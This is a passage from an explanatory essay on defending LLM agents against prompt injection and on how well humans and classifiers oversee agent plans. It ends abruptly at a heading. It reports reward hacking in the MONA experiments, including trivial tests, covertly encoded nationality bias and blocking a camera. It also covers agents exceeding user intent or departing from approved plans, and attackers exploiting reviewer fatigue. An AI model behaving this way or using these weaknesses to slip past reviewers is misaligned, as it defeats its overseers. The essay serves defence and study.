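In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe several ways to build agents that resist prompt injection. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their patterns limits what the agent can do.

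The action-selector pattern is the strictest. The model translates a request into one or more actions from a fixed list and never receives the results. A customer-service chatbot, for example, could fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct them to the password-change page. The company can review this short list once. But this kind of agent can't act on the results, so the shop's agent couldn't look through the matched pairs and pick out the doubtful ones for staff.

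In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls and then carries them out. The results can fill in blanks in later calls but can't add or remove a call. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan has two steps: read today's calendar, then email the boss. Nothing in the calendar can add a third step or change the recipient. But the pattern doesn't protect the text of the email, because that comes from the calendar.

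*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to this pattern, describes a version in which software checks the finished plan against fixed policies, such as rules about which information may go where. Nothing runs until the plan passes. A person could review the plan at the same point.

A fixed list can't express "if the refund is over £50, ask first". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore also describe a code-then-execute pattern, in which the plan is a computer program with conditions and loops. Their example is CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025.

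### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on a design with two language models that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the newer system as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but none of the emails or files that the task involves. It writes a program in a restricted version of the Python programming language.
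2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs to find something in a text, it calls a second, "quarantined" model. This model can read the text but has no tools, and it returns its answer in a required format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter keeps track of which values come from which others. Tags called capabilities record the source of each value and who may read it.
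5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy, which may allow the call, block it or require the user's approval.

In Willison's example, a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The policy always allows the assistant to read the email. But anyone could have written that email, so the assistant asks before sending the reminder unless the user already trusts the address it found there. A fixed list of steps wouldn't be enough, because the steps are the same whether the address is right or wrong.

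The shop's refund plan might look like this as a program:

```
charges = find_charges("1 October", "31 October")
for pair in match_duplicates(charges):
    if pair.amount <= 50 or ask_a_person(pair) == "yes":
        issue_refund(pair.second_charge)
        notify_customer(pair.second_charge)
write_report()
```

A reviewer who can read these six lines knows every sequence of tool calls the agent could make. The data determine how often the loop runs and when the agent asks staff, but they can't introduce an action that isn't in the program. The reviewer approves the rule for large refunds together with the refunds.

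The program doesn't limit the total, however, because the loop runs once for each pair, whether there are 31 or 400. The shop still needs its cumulative limit. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge is a burden on users.

### What the restrictions cost

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with prompt injections hidden in some of the data. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an early version of CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks.

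Part of the loss in task success comes from fixing the program in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by running CaMeL without policies on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which a main agent delegates work to four others. Across five models, success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points compared with ordinary agents, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

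Most of the failures occurred because the model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that another action was needed, but by then the program couldn't change. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, and the program continued as usual. The shop's program could likewise process September's charges if October's were missing. A designer can guard against this by having the program check the dates before issuing refunds.

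The policies have a further drawback. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks off and then on. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which always has its checks on. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | 70.8% |
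| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori with checks | 75.0% | 64.6% |

With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are about 19 to 27 points either way, so the small differences mean little. But policy checks have had a similar effect elsewhere. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, another system with data-flow rules, which completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Its developers concluded that many of the tasks require data flows that no secure policy would allow.

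Randori deals with this through "endorsements". When the model writes its program, before it has read any outside data, it can mark particular untrusted values as acceptable for a sensitive action. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill using details from a file, the model can endorse the use of those details for the payment. Without endorsements, success fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. The agent also practises on an artificial copy of the world until its program works, so it doesn't have to rewrite it halfway through a series of real payments.

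Endorsements could help a reviewer because they show exactly where a plan relies on information that nobody has checked. An employee with little time could read those lines first. The system can't determine whether an endorsement is wise, since that depends on what the file contains and whether the user meant the agent to follow it.

Low attack rates can also make a restrictive system look better than it is. *MetaPermit* (2026), a paper on access control for agents, found that some CaMeL runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7 stopped before completing the user's task, because the model has to produce a single well-formed program. Such runs can keep the attack rate low because an agent that stops early is unlikely to do what an attacker wants.

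Some later systems avoid most of the loss. Odersky and colleagues have the agent write short programs in Scala, whose compiler checks them before they run. Secret data arrives in a wrapper, and the compiler rejects any program that might take it out and send it somewhere. Across three models and two kinds of customer-service task, agents scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with this system than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of programming tasks, the one model tested dropped from 43.3% to 41.7%. In 131 security trials for each of two models, no secret appeared in the agent's output. With the wrapper removed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked no secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%.

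The agent in this system writes one short program, sees the result and then writes the next. That probably explains why it loses so little, but it also means a person never has a complete plan to approve. The compiler can guarantee that Ana's address won't reach Ben, but not that the refunds make sense, and Odersky and colleagues explicitly exclude correctness from their aims.

*Environment Steering* (2026) reports that data-flow rules raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7% compared with no defence, and also reduced successful attacks. The rules were too strict for one model, Kimi K2.5, and blocked some safe actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* explains that agents that work from a computer screen are a harder case, because they normally have to see the screen before choosing each action.

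### Several agents with separate plans

Checking each agent separately can also miss a problem in the overall plan when agents delegate work to one another. Suppose the shop has one agent that reads complaints, one that sends emails and a third that coordinates them, and each follows a fixed program. The email agent writes its program after it receives an instruction from the coordinator. If that instruction includes text from a complaint, a customer's words have helped determine the email agent's plan, even though every agent followed its program.

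Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in almost any hierarchy of two or more such agents, if at least one tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data influence an agent's plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases against ordinary agents, in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and in none with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the extra protection lowered success by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL also helps with review, because the user's request and other trusted information determine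 the whole system's plan. In principle, someone could replace each call to another agent with that agent's program and read the result as a single plan.

### Understanding every step but not the plan

Invariants, data-flow rules and cumulative limits all depend on someone knowing in advance what to forbid. A plan might satisfy every rule and still lead to an outcome the reviewer doesn't foresee. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players at first thought was a blunder. They could see where the stone had gone, but they recognised how good the move was only after the game.

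The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. Most goals that people give to agents are less exact. If the shop measures its agent by the number of complaints it closes, a strange but successful plan might be clever, or it might close complaints in a way that nobody wanted. A reviewer who doesn't understand why the plan works can't tell which.

In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent agents from learning such plans. They work with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that score. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. The paper focuses on multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone.

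Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step i that gives the highest expected value of

r(i) + γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An early action can therefore pay off because of what it makes possible later, whether or not anyone understands the connection. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with a judgement:

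r(i) + A(i)

Here A(i) is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only when the overseer can see how the preparation would help. Farquhar and colleagues say Christiano's approval-directed agents have a similar aim.

### Three experiments with MONA

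In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the researchers scored with those same tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA produced better code, though the measured reward was lower.

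The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model stopped mentioning nationality but learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and then based its decisions on the tone. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The swap did not affect the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

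This experiment is the most relevant to plan review because both steps looked acceptable when read separately, and the fault was in how the first influenced the second.

The third was a simple grid game in which the agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and score with both, but the MONA agent didn't. Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the overseer's judgements. Even with large errors, they could find a planning horizon at which the agent did the task properly, though that horizon sometimes had to be longer than MONA's single step.

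They also tested approval that depends on results. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job, and the hidden use of nationality returned. They conclude that the overseer should judge whether an action seems like a good idea, rather than whether it worked. Asking a better forecaster doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the forecaster might correctly predict a high score without mentioning that the agent would earn it in an unacceptable way.

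### What MONA gives up, and the replies

MONA agents will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary ones, because they aren't trained to maximize the total. They are also unlikely to discover anything like Move 37, since the overseer wouldn't have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could usually detect and correct. They developed it for future systems whose plans people might not be able to follow.

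A reviewer at the shop can make the same trade without training anything, by rejecting any step whose contribution to the goal they can't see. This will rule out some good plans. The reviewer could ask the agent to explain the step first, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can make it easier for an agent to get a bad action approved.

MONA also doesn't prevent harmful actions that take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. This gives the designer of an action vocabulary another reason to avoid actions like "run shell", since a single command could contain an entire scheme.

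Richard Ngo questioned this general approach in 2020, in *Arguments against myopic training*. One concern is that a model may learn to plan ahead for its own purposes even if its training rewards only the next step. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive for reward hacking over several steps but can't guarantee that a model won't do it. It's unclear from their experiments how much this matters, because the two with language models had only two steps each, and the longer one used a toy game.

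Liang and colleagues (2025) recommend almost the opposite. They show evaluators a simulation of an answer's consequences, to stop models from telling users what they want to hear. This can reveal mistakes that nobody would have predicted from the answer alone. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this method brings back the incentive to produce good-looking results by any means that work, and that judging actions in advance will be safer for very capable systems. At the shop, reviewing how last month's refunds turned out would help staff write better rules, but training the agent to minimise complaints could teach it to make complaining harder.

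## Whether reviewers find the faults

Cumulative limits and data-flow rules catch faults that somebody thought of in advance. Reviewers are meant to catch the rest, and the case for plan review depends on the assumption that they will. Since early 2025, several experiments have tested this assumption by giving people dangerous commands, flawed plans or finished work with a hidden mistake. In all of them, people let a large share of the faults through, often while feeling sure of their judgement.

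### One dangerous command among many prompts

The largest experiment concerns permission prompts. Anthropic ran it before making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. In this mode, a language-model classifier judges each action in place of the user. It lets safe actions run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

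Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands.

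| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers would have added little as a second check, since they stopped only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier let through. They might have read more carefully if they had seen only those prompts.

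Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The drop may also partly reflect differences between people, because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, because testers missed about five in six even early in a session.

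Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer would probably look harder at a command that could delete their own database. But the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, and many real mistakes are harder to spot.

Whether reviewers find faults also depends on what the prompt shows them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, analysed 290 reports of problems. Of these, 80 involved users who had let the agent run every action without asking, and 31 involved prompts that showed an opaque command, such as "python3 setup.py", rather than its effect on the user's files. Reading such a prompt more carefully wouldn't help much, because the reviewer would have to open the script to see what it does.

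### What a rejected plan tells us

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than prompts. That seems likely, and these figures are the best evidence for it from everyday use.

The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show that users find faults, because nobody knows which of those plans were faulty. Suppose 20 plans in every 100 contain a serious mistake. Users who reject 39 of the 100 might have caught all 20 or none. People also reject sound plans because they prefer a different approach or have remembered something they forgot to ask for. The 3% rejection rate for prompts is equally hard to interpret, since most commands are harmless.

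To measure whether reviewers find faults, researchers need plans whose quality they already know. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. An agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action from a predefined list. People editing a plan could open and read this list, so the set-up is close to reviewing plans built from a fixed set of actions.

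Half of the participants could edit the plan before it ran. Separately, half could check and correct each action during the run. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table gives the results for the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, followed by the plan's average quality in the two groups that could.

| Task | Original quality (out of 5) | Readers who judged the plan correctly | Quality after editing |
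| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | 2 | 11% and 20% | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Repay a credit card | 3 | 21% and 11% | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 10% and 3% | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% and 97% | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% and 84% | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Plan a trip | 5 | 81% and 81% | 4.7 and 4.6 |

Most people trusted every plan, including the faulty ones. The clearest example is the currency task, where the user wanted two transactions but the plan put both in one step, so the agent would carry out only one of them. A tutorial had explained that each step becomes a single action, and people who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step in two. The task failed every time when people couldn't edit, and in the two groups that could, 10% and 13% got the right result.

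The credit card result is less damning than it looks, because He and colleagues count any trust in an imperfect plan as a mistake. The agent still reached the correct outcome in 78% of the fully automatic runs, so someone who expected the plan to work was usually right.

Reviewers also damaged good plans. The alarm plan was already perfect, and the agent succeeded 95% and 89% of the time in the groups that left the plan alone, but only 75% and 82% of the time in the groups that could edit it. Participants who could edit found the work more demanding and were less confident in the plans.

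Checking actions during the run helped more consistently. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who could correct that choice when it was made, 22% to 23% ended up with a correct result, compared with 3% to 6% of those who couldn't. An organization that reviews only the plan would miss mistakes like this one.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and the participants were crowdworkers who earned a bonus of 5p for each good plan or correct result. Newer agents would make fewer of these mistakes, but their plans may not be easier to review, because the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot and reviewers will have seen fewer of them.

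### How developers treat a plan

Experienced users put more work into plans than these participants did. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. Many drafted the plan with the agent, asked it to justify its choices, and divided the work into pieces small enough to test separately. They did this partly to save effort later, because each time an agent fixes one thing, the developer may have to reread everything to check that nothing else changed.

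After the run, several reviewers treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. They judged the plan and spent less time on the code, which is reasonable only if the agent followed the plan. Few watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they had given it small tasks that finished quickly.

The developers also took other shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming summaries for anything odd, and trusting the agent when they lacked the expertise to judge its work. One had released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked fine. Others were stricter. One, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know how it worked.

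Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as a necessary adaptation to agents that produce more than anyone can read. Interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through. The sample is also narrow, since 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

### When the tests pass but the work is wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when people rely on passing tests. In their study, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the provided tests but silently broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

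Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They seldom failed through idleness, as the number of cases that reached each stage shows:

| Stage | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

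Participants fixed the other two less directly. The biggest loss came between the first two stages, where people reran an example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for.

One task closely resembles the shop's. The agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the example nor a sensible test with a cancelled charge would reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance wouldn't be zero. A member of staff reviewing Ana's case needs an equally specific check, such as whether she ends up having paid exactly once, which they can't learn by confirming that she received an email.

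Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

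After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. Their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, they chose their checks better and understood the results better, but didn't check more often. Practice could explain some of this. A visible failure also seemed to make people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is weak.

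The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in another. The tasks were also short and artificial, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

### Full records tire readers and summaries hide errors

If people miss faults because there is too much to read, a better display might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, with three studies of 12 people each. They used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser and the user can edit its plan, approve irreversible actions and review a record of every step.

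In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington state, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. The record contained the relevant steps, but participants found it long and repetitive.

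The second study tested three kinds of summary in place of the long record, which was still available. Participants looked at finished tasks and decided whether the answers were right.

| Summary | Contents | Wrong answers spotted | Average time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A short explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 390 seconds |
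| Specification | What the answer must satisfy, and what the agent assumed | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The participants' explanations are more revealing. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The agent had gone to a sensible website and taken sensible steps in a sensible order. But it had made a mistake in carrying out one of those steps, and the flowchart drew attention to their order instead.

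This is a serious problem for plan review because a plan is almost entirely process. "Find charges, match duplicates, issue refunds" is a reasonable sequence even if the agent will treat any two equal payments in a week as duplicates.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification and the full record in one display. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or lacking enough information, and clicking on a requirement or an assumption led to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

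With the new display, people who correctly spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose because they stopped rejecting correct ones. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6.

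The extra confidence may have come from the green ticks. The researchers prepared the display by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. The study had only 12 participants, all employees of one large technology company, so it can't rule out a real gain in accuracy. It does show that an overview with links to the details, as participants in the second study had requested, isn't enough by itself.

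The shop must also choose how much detail to show. A plan that lists each October refund and email separately would have 65 lines, and a tired employee could easily skip the one that repays the wrong person. A summary that says "repay 31 customers" is quick to read but wouldn't reveal the mistake. The tree of tasks described earlier lets staff open only the parts they doubt, but they first need a reason to doubt them. The stopping rule from task analysis could help the designer decide which steps to show in full, since it calls for more detail where mistakes are likely and expensive.

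An agent's assumptions are often more useful to a reviewer than its actions. Someone who knows the shop's customers can read "Two equal charges within a week count as one purchase" in a few seconds and see that it's wrong, but that assumption wouldn't be stated in any of the plan's 65 lines.

### When more questions mean less safety

Asking a person about every risky action looks cautious, but each question uses up some of the attention available for the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, represents this with a simple model. A guard gives each action a risk score and refers those above a threshold to a reviewer. The chance that the reviewer judges an action correctly is

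r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, is right half the time by the fiftieth, and from the sixty-fifth onwards is right only 20% of the time.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, and 10 dangerous ones are spread evenly among them. If the reviewer sees all 100, the formula gives an average reliability of about 56%, so between four and five dangerous actions get through. If a guard sends the reviewer only 25 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches all eight and two get through. But if the guard had sent only five of the dangerous actions, the other five would have run unreviewed, and sending all 100 would have been slightly safer.

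Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed to be approved or blocked. A language model supplied most of the risk scores.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to refer | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the guard refers everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

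An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action in a stream of harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that refers 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard refers only 26% of them, the attack fails until the stream reaches about 100 actions.

Turan's result comes from a simulation and follows from the assumption that reviewers get worse with use. The starting rate for rested reviewers is also generous, at 100%, whereas Anthropic's testers began at about 17%. With reviewers that weak, even the best threshold would let most of the dangerous actions through, so asking fewer questions is only part of the answer.

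People may not agree on which actions to refer, either. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. It labelled 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer and only 45 as the cautious one. The model was only imitating people, but real reviewers could easily disagree as much. A shop's owner and its accountant, for example, might disagree about a £45 refund.

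### Letting software screen first

The results from auto mode favour having a classifier check each action before any person does. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and a model rather than a person graded the harm.

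In an outside test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

The classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a shop manager who writes "sort out Ben's complaint" may or may not mean "send Ben £80", and a classifier has little evidence of which is meant.

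Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who actually reads every prompt. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Screening doesn't ensure that people will make good decisions about the remaining actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. For another, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants. The third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private information.

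| | Approve everything | Model screens first | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The screening model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who approved nearly half of them. Having fewer prompts didn't make people stricter, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The people who wrote rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked.

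Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many travellers would welcome that. People also weren't assigned to the groups entirely at random, because Yan recruited extra people for the third one later. But the result suggests that requiring approval isn't a safeguard by itself, since the shop's rule that staff must approve refunds over £50 protects nobody if they approve every one.

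### Saving people for the decisions that need them

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, asked software developers about permissions. It found that besides whether an action is allowed, they want to know whether it matches what they asked for, whether they can undo it, and whether they'll be able to work out afterwards what happened. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to build these concerns into an agent. Software blocks the actions on one list, allows the low-risk actions on another, and sends the rest to a person. The designer draws up the lists based on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

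A closed vocabulary makes these lists easier to write, because each action has a fixed meaning. The shop could let the agent search for charges, match them and write its report without asking, and could forbid refunds to a different card. The employee would still have to approve each remaining refund and each email, since neither can be undone, so October's 31 duplicates would produce 62 prompts. By the last dozen, the employee would have answered more prompts than Anthropic's testers had when they were catching about one dangerous command in twenty.

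The shop should therefore ask once about the whole batch, after the matching step and before any money moves. The page could begin with the total, the rule the agent used to match charges, and any assumptions it made, followed by the doubtful pairs and then the routine ones. Ordinary software rather than the agent should fill in any ticks, such as one confirming that no charge appears twice. This arrangement fits the evidence better than a list of prompts or a plan approved before the search, but none of these studies tested it.

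Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automated systems weakens the skills people need to supervise them. For example, someone who no longer handles refunds will gradually forget what an unusual refund looks like. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. Their position paper draws on research into automation but doesn't test these remedies on people who supervise agents.

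The shop could test its own reviewers. A manager could occasionally put a faulty refund in a practice plan, record whether the reviewer catches it, and show the reviewer the result. Participants in the Python experiment did better after seeing their own mistakes, so the exercise might improve the reviews. The manager would also learn how often reviewers at this shop approve a plan without checking it.

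## Whether agents carry out the plan that was approved

Even if a reviewer finds every fault in a plan, the agent may not follow the version that was approved. Carrying out a plan often takes many steps, and the agent has more results to read as it goes. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed that the agent had followed the plan, but two large studies from 2026 suggest that this is risky, at least for the models they tested.

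### Four ways to depart from a plan

An agent falls short on plan adherence when its trajectory departs from the declared plan. With the plan for Ana and Ben, this could happen in four ways:

- skipping a step: it refunds Ben's £80 without asking staff
- adding a step: it sends Ben a second email
- reordering steps: it refunds Ben and then asks staff whether it may
- doing a step differently: it refunds charge 131, but to another card

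The harm a departure does depends on the step. Refunding Ben before Ana makes no important difference, but refunding Ben before asking makes the question pointless. A step done differently is the hardest departure to notice, because the log still contains an "issue refund" action in the right place.

### A score for compliance

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for the first three kinds of departure. It studies agents that fix reported software bugs under a four-phase plan: navigation (find and read the relevant code), reproduction (write a test that fails because of the bug), patch (edit the code) and validation (test the repaired code). Software labels each action in the trajectory with a phase, then calculates three fractions.

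coverage = planned phases that appear ÷ all planned phases

order = longest series of planned phases that first appear in the right order ÷ all planned phases

fidelity = all planned phases ÷ (all planned phases + other kinds of phase that appear)

The overall score is their geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one reported run, the agent wrote a reproduction test at step 1, started reading the code at step 5, edited it at step 8 and began validation at step 10. The plan put reading before the reproduction test, so the first appearances in planned order are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequences, such as 1, 8, 10, contain three of the four numbers, so the order score is 3/4. All four phases appear, so coverage is 1. If nothing outside the plan appears, fidelity is also 1, and compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.91.

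Another run went straight from reading the code to editing it and then submitted the result. Its coverage and order scores are both 1/2, because a missing phase lowers both, so its compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63. Neither run fixed the bug.

The compliance score is a limited safeguard. The shop's plan uses six kinds of action. If the agent skips the question about Ben but does everything else in order, coverage and order are both 5/6 and compliance is still 0.89. If it asks the question and then refunds both of Ben's charges, compliance is 1, because repeated actions and arguments don't affect the score. The score is useful for comparing models over thousands of runs, but an auditor looking at a single run should compare its steps with the plan.

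### How four models followed a plan

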